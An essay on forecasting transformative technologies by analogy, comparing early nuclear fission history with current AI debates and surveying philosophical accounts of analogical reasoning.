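# Reasoning by Analogy About Transformative Technologies: When Early Evidence Justifies Expecting Large Effects

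## What is being forecast when a breakthrough is new

Reasoning by analogy about a new technology means forecasting its effects from those of an earlier one. The earlier technology, whose outcome is already known, is the source case, and the new one is the target case. Nuclear fission is the usual source case, because a laboratory finding in December 1938 led to a weapon that destroyed two cities less than seven years later. The target case that people now argue about most is artificial intelligence (AI). They usually disagree about whether AI will be a transformative technology, which is one that, like steam power and electricity, changes how a whole society works, produces or fights, not just a single trade or product.

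On 26 January 1939, according to the chronology in the Physics History Network's *Nuclear Fission, 1938-1942*, Niels Bohr and Enrico Fermi told a conference in Washington that uranium nuclei split when neutrons strike them. The splitting released a great deal of energy, but nobody yet knew whether it also released enough new neutrons to sustain a chain reaction, in which each split causes more. In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard recalled that finding out seemed urgent at once, with a world war plainly on the way.

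*Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) collects the widely varying opinions that scientists and newspapers expressed that year. Robert Oppenheimer, at Berkeley, first "proved" that fission was impossible. A few hours later he saw the evidence on an oscilloscope, and he was soon talking of bombs. According to one account repeated in *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), Fermi estimated the hole that a kilogram of exploding uranium would leave in Manhattan, then concluded that no such explosion would ever happen. Bohr told colleagues at Princeton in April that a bomb was out of the question, because separating enough of the rare isotope uranium-235 would take "the entire efforts of a country". Two weeks later he insisted publicly that a chain reaction in pure uranium-235 could, in theory, destroy everything for miles around a laboratory.

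Bethe, another physicist at the Washington conference, remembered long afterwards that most of his colleagues had seen at once that fission could lead to a new weapon. Documents from 1939 show that opinion was more mixed, and Badash and colleagues are surely right to trust them over memories formed after Hiroshima.

### Four claims in one forecast

Bohr's statements in April 1939 were consistent because one was about what a bomb would do and the other was about whether anyone could make it. Someone who said that year that fission would change the world was making four claims: that the technology could be built, that it would arrive by some date, that it would have large effects once it arrived, and that somebody should act on it now.

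Albert Einstein distinguished between the likelihood of a chain reaction, the likelihood of a bomb, and a bomb's possible effects when he wrote to President Roosevelt on 2 August 1939, in a letter that Szilard had drafted. Einstein (1939), in *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*, thought it "almost certain" that a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium could be achieved in the immediate future. He considered bombs conceivable but "much less certain". A single bomb that exploded aboard a boat might destroy a whole port and some of the land around it, though it might be too heavy for an aircraft. He asked for a trusted person to link the government with the physicists, attention to the supply of uranium ore, and help for experiments then running on university budgets. These requests were modest enough that Roosevelt could find them sensible even if he thought a bomb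 unlikely.

Crewed flight to Mars shows why claims about a technology's feasibility, timing, effects and funding need separate support. Uncrewed craft have landed on Mars, people have walked on the Moon and lived in orbit for more than a year at a stretch, and no law of physics forbids sending a crew. This is good evidence that the trip is feasible, but it doesn't show when it will happen. Engineers have thought it possible for decades, and no one has made it yet. Feasibility also doesn't imply that a landing would change much on Earth, since the Moon landings left most people's lives as they were. People who agree on all of this can still disagree about whether a government should spend anything on the project this year.

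Forecasts about atomic energy showed the same split between feasibility and timing well before 1939. The Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky wrote in 1922 that people would inevitably gain control of it, perhaps soon and perhaps in a century. The British biochemist J. B. S. Haldane also expected eventual success, but thought travel to the Moon would come first. The first atomic bombs preceded the first Moon landing by 24 years.

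A working demonstration can leave large engineering questions open. *Statement Of The Problem*, a chapter of Henry Smyth's official American account of the bomb project hosted by the Nuclear Weapon Archive, compares the gap between a controlled chain reaction and a large-scale power source or explosive to the gap between discovering fire and manufacturing a steam locomotive. In a bomb, the chain reaction has to build up extremely fast, or the uranium flies apart and the reaction stops with most of the energy unused. By 1940 physicists saw no insurmountable obstacle to producing uranium metal, but they had grave doubts about how long it would take and what it would cost. Just finding out whether a slow chain reaction would work seemed likely to take a year and $100,000.

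Smyth added that the time and money needed depended partly on policy decisions, so the four claims are distinct but not independent. Bohr's objection, for example, was nearly right about the engineering, since the United States did end up separating isotopes on an industrial scale. It failed as a forecast because he seems to have assumed that no country would make the effort. When the bomb was built depended partly on whether governments believed the people who said it was possible.

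Some people acted despite doubts about feasibility. George Pegram, a dean at Columbia University, thought an explosive unlikely, but he believed a possible million-fold gain in energy per pound had to be explored and put Fermi in touch with the US Navy. In London the physicist George Thomson gave a power source an even chance and thought an explosive far less likely, but he still had ministers looking for uranium within days. In October 1939 Szilard (1939), in *The Possibility of a Large-Scale Experiment in the Immediate Future*, described to a government committee an arrangement of about 100 tons of graphite with 10 to 20 tons of uranium oxide. He told the committee that nobody could forecast with any assurance whether it would work. For others, similar doubts were a reason not to act. Henry Tizard, the British government's chief scientific adviser, felt that a bomb could not be made, and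 when war came British scientists found it easy to turn to other matters.

In *Statement by Mr. Churchill*, Winston Churchill wrote that by 1939 scientists in many countries recognised the release of energy by fission as a possibility, but few would have ventured to predict a bomb by 1945. The British government nevertheless thought research was right because the potential was so great, even with many competing demands on its scientists. Churchill wrote this knowing the outcome, which may have made the decision look steadier than it was. Badash and colleagues found that British uranium research was in danger of being abandoned before the spring of 1940.

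### Why forecasters reach for analogy

People usually estimate how something will turn out by looking at how it turned out before. In early 1939 nobody had built a reactor or an atomic bomb, so there was no success rate or average delay to consult. The other usual method is to calculate from theory, which physicists were only partly equipped to do. Smyth reported that by 1940 they could in principle calculate the critical size, the smallest amount of material in which a chain reaction sustains itself. But they knew the necessary constants so poorly that estimates for a bomb ranged from one to one hundred kilograms of uranium-235.

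When a technology has no track record and its theory is unfinished, people judge it by the record of something else. The British physicist Francis Aston, defending atomic research in 1922, compared it to fire. He imagined elderly, apelike ancestors grumbling at cooked food and warning of the dangers of the new invention, and remarked that history had hardly borne them out. In 1939 C. P. Snow, a scientist and novelist who edited the magazine *Discovery*, used aviation as his comparison. He thought aircraft had made life poorer and saw no reason to expect people to use a uranium bomb better. Aston and Snow reached opposite conclusions about much the same prospect because they started from different comparisons, neither of which had any bearing on whether a bomb would work.

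Otto Frisch, who had helped to explain fission, judged the feasibility of a chain reaction by comparison with natural uranium deposits. Because these deposits remain intact in the ground, he inferred that fission must release too few neutrons for a chain reaction. The inference failed because engineers could purify uranium, arrange it and separate its isotopes, none of which had happened to the ore in the ground.

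### Which machine an AI forecast is about

Arguments about AI are also confusing because forecasts often concern different systems from the ones people can try today. A large language model is a neural network (software that learns by adjusting a very large set of internal numbers to fit examples) trained on large amounts of text, and usually trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, is a large language model that users converse with. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in many steps with little human direction, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment.

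The other two terms refer to levels of ability. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches people across the full range of intellectual tasks. Superintelligence means AI that is far better than the best people at nearly all of those tasks.

In *Are you suggesting that ChatGPT could kill us all?*, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who have long worked on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, answer no. They worry about later systems and regard chatbots as "a pit stop along the way" to superintelligence. They treat feasibility, timing, effects and response as separate claims. After decades of work, they judge that there is no barrier in principle. They say they do not know the timing, and that a breakthrough could come tomorrow or be a decade off. They expect the effects to be catastrophic, and they want an aggressive international response now because they think the evidence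 of danger already far exceeds what such a response requires.

Soares and Yudkowsky support their refusal to give a date by arguing that, historically, predicting when a technology will arrive has been much harder than predicting that it will. Haldane's forecast fits this claim, but a few remembered successes are weak support because people forget most predictions of technologies that never came. They also note that Microsoft, Amazon and Google announced plans to spend $75 to $100 billion on AI data centres in 2025. Spending on that scale shows what the companies are trying to build and may well bring the date forward, but it is much weaker evidence that the goal can be reached. Soares and Yudkowsky themselves say it does not mean smarter-than-human AI is imminent.

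### Transformationalists and skeptics

If the evidence on AI leaves so much open, people's forecasts must also depend on something else. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) set aside whether AGI would be good or bad and ask why informed people disagree about whether AI will transform society at all. They argue that the disagreement rests largely on people's views of history and of how technology changes over time, and much less on facts about the machines. "Largely" is their judgement, based on a close reading of prominent writers rather than a survey of researchers.

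They call the two camps transformationalists and skeptics, and divide each into strong and weak forms. "Strong" and "weak" describe a person's attitude to certainty, not the size of the effect they expect.

Strong transformationalists hold that the transformation is inevitable. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, wrote in 1983 that people could be more certain that it would come than of the technical route to it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argues that each technology grows quickly and then levels off, but a faster-growing one always takes over, so progress as a whole stays exponential. He expects human and machine intelligence to merge in the mid-2040s. Weak transformationalists say only that the transformation is likely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom says it depends on present trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible. He thinks both conditions are probable but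 not guaranteed. His 2014 estimate of the date drew on surveys of experts. Fisher and Severini object that only 31% of those approached for the more recent survey replied, and that about 68% of respondents came from conferences the pollsters had run, which probably favoured people who already took the idea seriously.

Weak skeptics accept long-range forecasting but dispute the shape of the curve. Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, thinks that growth under competition always meets a limit and therefore follows an S-curve. Strong skeptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, doubt that anyone can make useful long-range forecasts at all. The economist Daron Acemoglu is close to this view and deliberately limited his estimate of AI's economic impact to ten years.

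The quarrel between Kurzweil and Modis shows how two people can share data and still disagree. The standard S-curve is

x(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))),

where K is the ceiling, r the growth rate and t₀ the midpoint. Long before the midpoint this is almost exactly K·e^(−r·t₀)·e^(r·t), which is plain exponential growth. Early data therefore reveal r and the product K·e^(−r·t₀), but not K itself: a high ceiling with a late midpoint fits as well as a low ceiling with an early one. Kurzweil says that he and Modis differ only over how long the levelling off will take, and early data cannot decide that. Modis had his own trouble with ceilings. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to settle at about 72%. In the United States it has since reached about 92%.

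From these positions Fisher and Severini draw three questions that they think science cannot settle: whether non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, over what span of time anyone should forecast, and whether innovations will outpace the bottlenecks that hold them up. Their case is strongest on the time span, because forecasters must choose how much history to count before they use the data. On bottlenecks there are at least measurements to argue over, including an estimate they cite that research productivity halves roughly every 13 years.

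Their case is weakest on feasibility. In February 1939, views on whether fission could sustain a chain reaction also seemed to depend on temperament. In March, experiments in Paris and New York detected the neutrons that a chain reaction would need, and the debate turned to how many fission released. Whether AI allows a similar test depends on what "intelligence" means. If it means inner understanding, perhaps no experiment will satisfy everyone. But a forecast of large effects on society depends on whether AI can do the work that people do, and tests can settle much of that question.

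Fisher and Severini also note that such a forecast can help make itself true, because anyone who believes AGI is coming has a strong motive to build it first. They conclude that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be in large part because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

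## How an argument by analogy works and what makes it strong

Frisch's argument about uranium ore has the same form as every other argument by analogy. The philosopher Paul Bartha sets out that form in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013):

1. The source case S resembles the target case T in certain known respects.
2. S has a further feature, Q.
3. Therefore T also has Q, or some similar feature Q*.

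Both premises can be true while the conclusion is false, as happened to Frisch. At best the premises give the conclusion some support, and philosophers have long disagreed about where that support comes from.

### Reid's argument for life on other planets

In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid pointed out that the other planets orbit the sun as the Earth does, take their light from it and turn on their axes, and that several have moons. He concluded that it was "not unreasonable to think" that living creatures inhabited them. Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science who published an influential book on models and analogies in 1966, set out arguments like this in two columns. Here is Reid's argument applied to Mars, with a row added for a difference astronomers discovered later.

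| | Earth (source case) | Mars (target case) |
|---|---|---|
| Known similarities | Orbits the sun | Orbits the sun |
| | Has a moon | Has moons |
| | Turns on its axis | Turns on its axis |
| | Is subject to gravity | Is subject to gravity |
| Known difference | Has liquid water on its surface | Has none today |
| Inferred similarity | Supports life | May support life |

Hesse's horizontal relations run across the table and are the similarities and differences between the two planets. Her vertical relations run down a single column and connect the Earth's orbit, moon and rotation with the fact that it supports life. Reid's argument depends on this vertical connection, the causal link within a case, though he never describes it.

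The economist John Maynard Keynes named the parts of such a comparison in 1921. The positive analogy is the known similarities, the negative analogy is the known differences, and the neutral analogy is every feature of the source case that nobody has yet checked for in the target. In Reid's day, the neutral analogy between Earth and Mars included moons, because astronomers did not find the moons of Mars until 1877, and it still includes life.

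### Why counting similarities fails

The obvious way to judge an analogy is to count the resemblances. John Stuart Mill held that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant makes the conclusion more probable. If two things agree in nine properties out of ten, he thought, the probability is 0.9 that they will agree in the next. He applied this rule only where people already know a lot about both things, and he dismissed Reid's argument because people knew so little about the planets.

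Mill's rule treats the known properties as a random sample of all the properties. But nobody can say how many properties a planet has, or whether "orbits the sun" is one similarity or several. People also choose which properties to mention, with supporters of the conclusion listing similarities and critics listing differences.

Some similarities give an argument by analogy no support, as the philosopher Peter Achinstein showed in 1964 with an example about swans and line segments. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical properties as the relation "is congruent with" (has the same length as) among line segments. Each holds between any item and itself, works in both directions, and carries over: if a matches b and b matches c, then a matches c. Swans of the same colour often live in groups, but it would be absurd to infer that line segments of the same length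 also occur in groups, because the logical properties of "same colour" are not why swans live together.

A similarity can even weaken an argument. In 1993, Christopher McKay suggested that simple life might exist on Mars because microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes. Mars is more like Antarctica now than it was 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer. But ancient Mars was probably a better place for life, because cold tends to prevent it.

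Textbooks offer other rules of thumb. For example, a modest conclusion needs less support, and a comparison is weaker when we know little about the two cases. These rules can conflict. The logician Susan Stebbing found Reid's argument suggestive because its conclusion was modest, while Mill rejected it because there was so much Reid did not know.

### Hesse's causal condition

Hesse accepted an argument by analogy only if the shared features are causally related to the inferred feature in the source case, and there is no strong reason to deny that the same kind of relation could hold in the target. She also ruled out any analogy in which the target is known to lack an essential property or causal relation of the source.

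Reid's argument looks weak under these conditions. Sunlight clearly matters to life on Earth, but Reid had no explanation of what a moon or a daily rotation contributes. Liquid water does seem essential, so the argument fails for Mars today, though not for Mars several billion years ago, when it had water. In *By Parallel Reasoning*, a review of Bartha's 2010 book of the same name, Easwaran notes that some scientists conjecture that life on Earth began in tide pools. If the conjecture is right, Reid's comparison of moons overlooks a difference that may defeat his argument, because the moons of Mars are too small ever to have raised tides. Which features count as essential depends on how well people understand the source case, and that understanding can change long after someone has drawn the analogy.

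Critics usually say that Hesse's conditions are too strict. They exclude every analogy in mathematics, because mathematical relations are not causal, and every argument from a strong correlation whose cause is unknown. Her ban on essential differences also applies to a pair of cases as a whole, even though a difference that undermines one inference may not matter to another. Few would now defend her further requirement that the two cases share observable features. The analogy between gravity and electrical force, for example, has been very fruitful in physics, though it rests mostly on their laws having the same mathematical form.

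John Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, gives reasons to think that a causal link is not enough either. Sound waves and water waves need a medium to carry them, and that is a causal fact about waves. Nineteenth-century physicists knew that light was a wave, so they inferred that it also had a medium, the ether. They were wrong, even though the source cases had a real causal link and they knew of no relevant difference in the target. Norton also objects that philosophers have no agreed account of what causation is, so nobody can apply Hesse's condition mechanically. This objection matters less in practice, since people who argue about a new technology can often agree on what caused what in an old one. The ether example is more worrying for a forecaster because, although Hesse's condition is good for rejecting bad analogies, an argument that meets it can easily have a false conclusion.

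### Bartha's articulation model

Bartha keeps Hesse's emphasis on the vertical relations but allows more kinds of them. Under his "articulation model", whoever offers an analogy must first state exactly how the known features are linked to Q in the source case. The next step is to ask whether the same kind of link could hold in the target. Features that are essential to the link are called critical. The argument passes if the target is known to share at least one critical feature and is not known to lack any of them.

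Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, illustrates the procedure with rectangles and boxes. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. If the sides are x and y, a fixed perimeter means that x + y = c for some constant c, so the area is x(c − x). Its rate of change, c − 2x, is zero when x = c/2, which makes the sides equal. This proof uses a formula for area, a fixed sum of sides and a theorem about maximum values. Each has a counterpart for boxes whose edges have a fixed total length. The volume is xyz, the sum x + y + z is constant, and a similar theorem covers functions of two variables. It is therefore reasonable to conjecture, even without a proof, that the cube has the largest volume.

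Other links run from causes to effects. Beta-blockers slow an animal's heart by blocking its receptors for adrenaline, and adrenaline affects the human heart in the same way, so beta-blockers should slow the human heart too. An analogy can also run from effects back to an explanation. In 1769 Joseph Priestley noted that there is no electrical influence inside a hollow charged sphere, just as there is no gravitational force inside a hollow sphere of matter, and he suggested that electrical force therefore weakens with the square of distance, as gravity does. Forecasts of a technology's effects nearly always run from causes to effects, so they need to explain how the earlier technology produced its effects, not just list what the two inventions have in common.

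Frisch's argument fails this test, because the features of the ore that engineers could change were critical ones.

The model still leaves a lot to judgement. Easwaran admires the classification of links but finds some of the rules for identifying critical features ad hoc. When Bartha leaves part of the evaluation to "good judgment", Easwaran thinks he comes close to giving up on having a model. Norton expects any general scheme to run into this problem, because each refinement deals with some awkward cases and leaves others. Bartha's version also needs a sound theory of every kind of link it admits. Bartha replies that he never meant to supply a logic, only guidance for a conversation between an analogy's proponent and a polite, moderately doubtful critic. That is a fair reply, but it means the model cannot settle disagreements about which features are critical.

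### Norton's local facts

Norton rejects general rules for analogy. He holds that an analogical inference is good when a particular fact applies to both cases and justifies the inference, so we judge the inference by investigating that fact.

Norton's simplest example is Galileo's discovery of mountains on the moon. Through his telescope, Galileo saw points of light appear ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight, then grow and join it, just as mountain peaks on Earth catch the sun while the plains are still dark. He used geometry to calculate that the highest lunar mountain rose about four miles. According to Norton, the conclusion rested on the fact that sunlight travels in straight lines and casts shadows in both places, and the resemblance to Earth was little more than a convenient way to describe this. Galileo could have made the same argument by comparing the mountains to a nose that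 catches the light of a lantern as a head turns.

Frisch himself had more success with another analogy, which he and the physicist Lise Meitner used in 1939 to explain fission. They compared the uranium nucleus to a drop of liquid, which can break apart at a slight tap. Surface tension holds a drop together, with an energy proportional to the drop's surface area. If a nucleus with A protons and neutrons has a volume proportional to A, its surface area is proportional to A^(2/3). Its Z protons also repel one another, with an energy roughly proportional to Z²/A^(1/3). The ratio of repulsion to surface energy is therefore proportional to Z²/A, which measures how close a nucleus is to splitting. In the model, a nucleus becomes unstable when Z²/A reaches about 42.2. For uranium-238, which has 92 protons, the value is 92²/238, or about 35.6, which is close enough to make fission unsurprising.

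The physicists John Blatt and Victor Weisskopf later listed the similarities and differences between nuclei and drops. One difference was that quantum mechanics governs the particles in a nucleus, while the molecules in a drop move classically. They suspected that the analogy was "only very superficial", but they tested it by calculating what the model implied and comparing that with measurements, rather than by weighing one list against the other. The model did badly on the energy levels of excited nuclei and well on the limit for fission. Since the analogy's accuracy depended on what it was used to predict, it makes little sense to ask whether a nucleus is "really like" a drop.

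If the shared fact is strong enough, the analogy becomes a deduction. Suppose a used car's age, make, mileage, condition, colour and accident history determine what a certain buyer would pay for it. Then if we know what the buyer would pay for one car, we can deduce what they would pay for any other car that matches it on all six. In general, Q = F(P₁, …, Pₘ), where the P's are the factors that determine Q. We don't need to know the function F, but the list of factors has to be complete. Nobody has a complete list of the factors that determined the effects of electricity or fission, let alone those of a technology that has only just appeared.

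Bartha agrees that Norton's account fits Galileo, who already had good evidence about how light behaves. He objects that in many other cases the shared fact is what people are trying to discover. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought that the lines in hydrogen's spectrum might be produced in the same way as a tuning fork's notes, and looked for whole-number ratios between the frequencies. They had no separate evidence that atoms behave like tuning forks, so on Norton's account the analogy was unwarranted, although it was sensible to pursue at the time. Norton also does not say how to find the relevant fact. Forecasters of a new technology are usually in the same position as these physicists, and by the time they know the fact that covers both cases, they hardly need the analogy.

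### Franklin's pointed rods

In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve ways in which lightning resembled the "electrical fluid" that experimenters produced in the laboratory. Both gave light of the same colour, moved swiftly along a crooked path, travelled through metals, made a cracking noise and could exist in water or ice. They also tore bodies apart, killed animals, melted metals, set things on fire and left a sulphurous smell. Pointed objects attracted the electrical fluid, but nobody knew whether they attracted lightning. Since the two agreed wherever he could compare them, Franklin suggested that they probably agreed in this too, and he called for an experiment to test it.

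Franklin listed twelve similarities and no differences, so by Mill's count the conclusion should be close to certain. But Franklin chose the list himself, and some of the similarities, such as the light and its colour, are hardly independent. He also left out the most obvious difference, that lightning is vastly larger than any laboratory spark.

The argument fails a strict reading of Hesse's condition, because nobody knew of a causal connection between, say, the smell and the attraction to points. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a reason to reject the condition, since Franklin's argument was clearly good and rested only on correlation. But Franklin may have known more than that. In *Observations and Suppositions Towards Forming a New Hypothesis*, a paper on thunderstorms from the same year, he described how certain bodies hold the "Electric Fire" put into them until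 another body with less of it comes near, when it passes across with a snap. This is the start of a mechanism that could work in a cloud as well as on a laboratory bench, though it doesn't explain the effect of points.

Bartha's test gives a clearer result. Franklin's conclusion was worth testing because the twelve features went together with attraction to points in the laboratory, lightning shared all twelve, and Franklin knew of no critical difference. In Norton's terms, the fact that mattered was that lightning is an electrical discharge, which was still in doubt in 1749. Norton's approach is the most useful for choosing an experiment, because it directs attention to whether the clouds are electrified.

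Experimenters tested this on 10 May 1752, according to Physics Today's *Benjamin Franklin and lightning rods*. During a thunderstorm over the French village of Marly-la-Ville, a retired dragoon drew sparks from a 13-metre iron rod, which silk ropes and wine bottles insulated from the ground. The naturalist Thomas-François Dalibard had instructed him, following Franklin's proposal. Within weeks of hearing the news, people across Europe had repeated the experiment. The sparks showed that thunderclouds are electrified. Franklin's twelve resemblances had not been enough to show this, but they were a very good reason to run the experiment.

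### Worth investigating or probable

Calling a hypothesis plausible can mean that it has a fair probability of being true, or only that it deserves to be investigated. Several incompatible hypotheses can all deserve investigation, but their probabilities cannot add up to more than one.

Bartha's main justification for analogy supports only the weaker meaning. Easwaran explains it with a used-car buyer who is still considering a car she knows is a red 2006 Toyota Prius. All she knows about a second car is that it is a red Toyota. It may match the first in everything she cares about, so it would be unreasonable to rule it out already, but it doesn't follow that she will probably want it. Similarly, if a target shares some critical features with the source and is not known to lack any, it would be unreasonable to rule out that it has Q.

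Probability theory gives another reason for caution. Write H for the hypothesis, K for what people already know and E for a piece of evidence. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability, is

Pr(H | E, K) = Pr(H | K) × Pr(E | H, K) / Pr(E | K).

The similarities in an analogy are usually part of K already. Franklin knew what lightning looked like before he wrote his list. If E is part of K, then Pr(E | H, K) and Pr(E | K) are both 1, and the probability of H doesn't change. The sparks at Marly were new evidence, so they could change it. An analogy can still affect the starting value, Pr(H | K). The philosopher Wesley Salmon thought this was one of the main uses of analogy, since an analogy can show that a hypothesis is serious enough to get a starting probability that later evidence could raise. But there is no agreed rule for setting that value.

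Some philosophers think an analogy can be stronger when it brings in new data. Radin Dardashti and colleagues argued in 2017 that laboratory systems that obey the same equations as black holes can provide evidence about real black holes. Their critics reply that nobody knows whether those equations describe real black holes. Even a careful experiment on the source case leaves open whether the target works the same way.

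Two analogies that look about equally reasonable can turn out very differently. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine (sold as Demerol), made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect he and his colleagues had seen only with morphine. He guessed that the compound might also relieve pain, and tests on animals and then people showed that it did. The physicists who compared atoms to tuning forks also had a reasonable idea, but the spectra did not show the whole-number ratios they expected, and quantum mechanics later explained the spectra in an entirely different way. In both cases, people learned whether the analogy held by testing it.

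Much of the misuse of analogy in forecasting comes from confusing whether an effect is worth investigating with whether it is likely. Someone who finds that a new technology shares critical features with fission, and knows of no critical difference, has shown that large effects are worth investigating. Showing that they are likely requires more, such as direct evidence about the technology or a record of how often similar comparisons have proved correct. Critics make the opposite mistake when they find a flaw in the analogy and conclude that the effects are unlikely, just as it would be a mistake to conclude that Mars is lifeless because Reid's argument fails.

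### Surface similarities and deep causes

People are not very good at finding the analogies that would help them most. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, distinguishes surface similarity, where the things in two situations look alike, from structural similarity, where different things are related in the same way. Water pushed through a pipe and current driven through a wire have a similar structure but look nothing alike. In early experiments, researchers gave people stories to remember and later showed them new cases. The participants mostly recalled stories that resembled the new case on the surface and missed the more useful ones, which shared its structure.

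Critics thought that memorising stories for an experiment was too artificial. When researchers instead asked people to make a persuasive argument, they came up with many more analogies, but they might have been inventing them rather than remembering them. In 2015 Trench and Minervino avoided this problem by using popular films, such as *Jurassic Park*, that their participants had already seen. They described a situation with the same structure as one in a film and asked for a persuasive analogy. 70% of participants used the film when the situation also resembled it on the surface, compared with 30% when it did not.

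Gentner points out that the habit is less harmful than it sounds, because things that look alike in ordinary life often work alike, and because experts get better at recognising structure in their own field. A forecaster looking for precedents for an entirely new technology probably can't count on either. A structural match is also not enough to make an inference sound. Gentner's theory holds that people prefer analogies that carry over a whole system of connected relations. The Antarctic example is a counterexample to using this preference as a standard for judging arguments, because the closer structural match gives the weaker case for life.

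Eliezer Yudkowsky made a broader complaint about surface similarity in an essay of 22 June 2008. MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* reprints a summary of his argument that things with surface similarities need not work the same way, and that studying one is usually a poor way to understand another unless the two are alike on a deep level. His example was a computer chip, which adds numbers because its designers understood addition well enough to prove that the transistors would carry it out. Any resemblance to an abacus is irrelevant, because the chip would work just as well if nobody had ever made one. He thought that people who expected a neural network to be intelligent because it was "just like the human brain" had no such understanding, and so had no good reason for their expectation.

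Several readers were unconvinced. The economist Robin Hanson, who had used patterns in past transitions to forecast the effects of advanced AI, replied that he had interpreted those patterns in terms of deeper causes, and that Yudkowsky seemed not to recognise the abstractions involved. Another commenter thought Yudkowsky's own "deep causes" were worse grounded than the analogies he attacked, because neurons exist and can be studied, whereas someone who talks about "cognitive algorithms" that nobody has observed can claim they do whatever would support the argument. This is a good objection to a causal story that nobody has checked, but it doesn't apply to the example of the chip, because the designers can trace each step. A commenter on *Failure By Analogy*, Yudkowsky's follow-up, defended analogy as a "guess generator". Birds flap their wings, so flapping is reasonable to try in a flying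 machine, provided that nobody assumes it will work.

Yudkowsky's example has held up poorly, because neural networks have since become the basis of the most capable AI systems. His principle has held up better. The networks' resemblance to the brain was a sound reason to try them, but it never established that large ones would be able to write or reason. Engineers found that out by training them and testing the results.

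## Nuclear fission from 1933 to 1942: what was known at each step

An analogy with fission depends on the causal links in that case, so it matters what they were and when physicists learned of them. In 1933 nobody knew of a process that would release nuclear energy on a useful scale. By the end of 1942 a reactor had run in Chicago, and the United States was committing itself to building factories for bomb material. In the years between, physicists answered a series of mostly quantitative questions.

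### A chain reaction without a fuel

Physicists had known for decades that nuclei hold a lot of energy. When a uranium atom gives off an alpha particle, it releases about a million times as much energy as an atom does in burning, but uranium does this very slowly. In *The World Set Free* (1914), the novelist H. G. Wells imagined that in 1933 scientists would find a way to speed it up. By 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton could set off nuclear reactions with a particle accelerator, but nearly all of their particles missed the nuclei, so the machine used far more energy than the reactions released.

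On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the nucleus, told the British Association that anyone who looked to atomic transmutations for power was expecting "the merest moonshine". The notes to Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968) also quote a longer version, in which Rutherford doubted that people would ever control atomic energy well enough to make it commercially valuable. He was right about the accelerators of 1933, but to doubt that it would ever happen, he also had to assume that nobody would find another way to break up nuclei.

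Szilard read about the speech in the newspapers. While crossing a London street, he realised that neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, might do what accelerated particles could not. A neutron has no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel it. If absorbing one neutron made the nucleus of some element split and release two, a large enough mass of that element would sustain a chain reaction.

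Szilard now knew what kind of element to look for, but not whether one existed. His first candidate was beryllium, because published atomic masses suggested that its nucleus could break apart and release a neutron. But the published mass of helium was wrong, and beryllium is stable. In the spring of 1934 he applied for a patent that set out the laws of a chain reaction, including the idea of a critical size, and named uranium and thorium as elements heavy enough to release energy by breaking up. He assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

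Szilard wanted someone to test all 92 elements but could not interest other physicists. According to a review of his life in The New York Review of Books, he tried beryllium and indium himself but never tested uranium. On 21 December 1938 he asked the Admiralty to withdraw the patent as useless. The chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were in Berlin that same week, finishing the work on uranium that proved him right.

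### What one split nucleus releases

Fermi bombarded uranium with neutrons in Rome and believed he had made new elements heavier than uranium. Hahn and Strassmann later did the same and found barium among the products. A uranium nucleus has 92 protons and a barium nucleus has 56, and no known reaction removed so many protons at once. Meitner and Frisch concluded that the nucleus had split in two, with the other 36 protons going into krypton.

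The products of fission weigh slightly less than the uranium nucleus and the neutron that struck it, and the missing mass appears as energy, about 200 million electronvolts (MeV) per fission. Burning paper releases only a few electronvolts per molecule, so *The Atomic Bomb* (Nagamiya, 2026) puts the ratio between the two at nearly a hundred million. Frisch detected the energetic fragments in Copenhagen in mid-January 1939. Herbert Anderson, a graduate student at Columbia University, saw the pulses produced by such fragments on an oscilloscope on 25 January, as he recalled in *The Legacy of Fermi and Szilard*.

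From then on, any physicist could calculate how much energy a given amount of uranium would release if all of it split. For one kilogram of uranium-235:

- Number of nuclei: (1,000 / 235) × 6.02 × 10²³ ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁴
- Energy per fission: 200 MeV ≈ 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules
- Total: about 8.2 × 10¹³ joules

A kiloton of TNT releases about 4.2 × 10¹² joules, so the total is roughly 20 kilotons. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, of which Nagamiya says only 1.38% split. That is a little under 0.9 kilograms, which would release 17 kilotons by this calculation. The actual yield was about 15 kilotons.

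Physicists could therefore calculate the size of the effect more than six years before anyone produced it, without knowing whether anyone could. Radioactive decay was already known to release a large amount of energy per atom, but in decades it had not led to a power source. The important difference was that a neutron triggered fission, so fission could spread if it also released neutrons.

### How many neutrons survive

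Heavy nuclei have more neutrons per proton than lighter ones, so the fragments of a split uranium nucleus start with too many neutrons to be stable. Fermi suggested at the Washington conference in January that the fragments might emit some of them. This was a guess, which three groups tested within about two months.

Fermi's group at Columbia found that uranium emitted more neutrons than it absorbed. Szilard objected that the neutrons from their source were energetic enough to knock an extra neutron out of a nucleus without splitting it. He lent them a source of slower neutrons, and they still found an excess. Szilard and Walter Zinn detected fast neutrons from fission in a separate experiment. In Paris, Frédéric Joliot, Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski estimated 3.5 neutrons per fission, compared with the actual average of about 2.5 for uranium-235.

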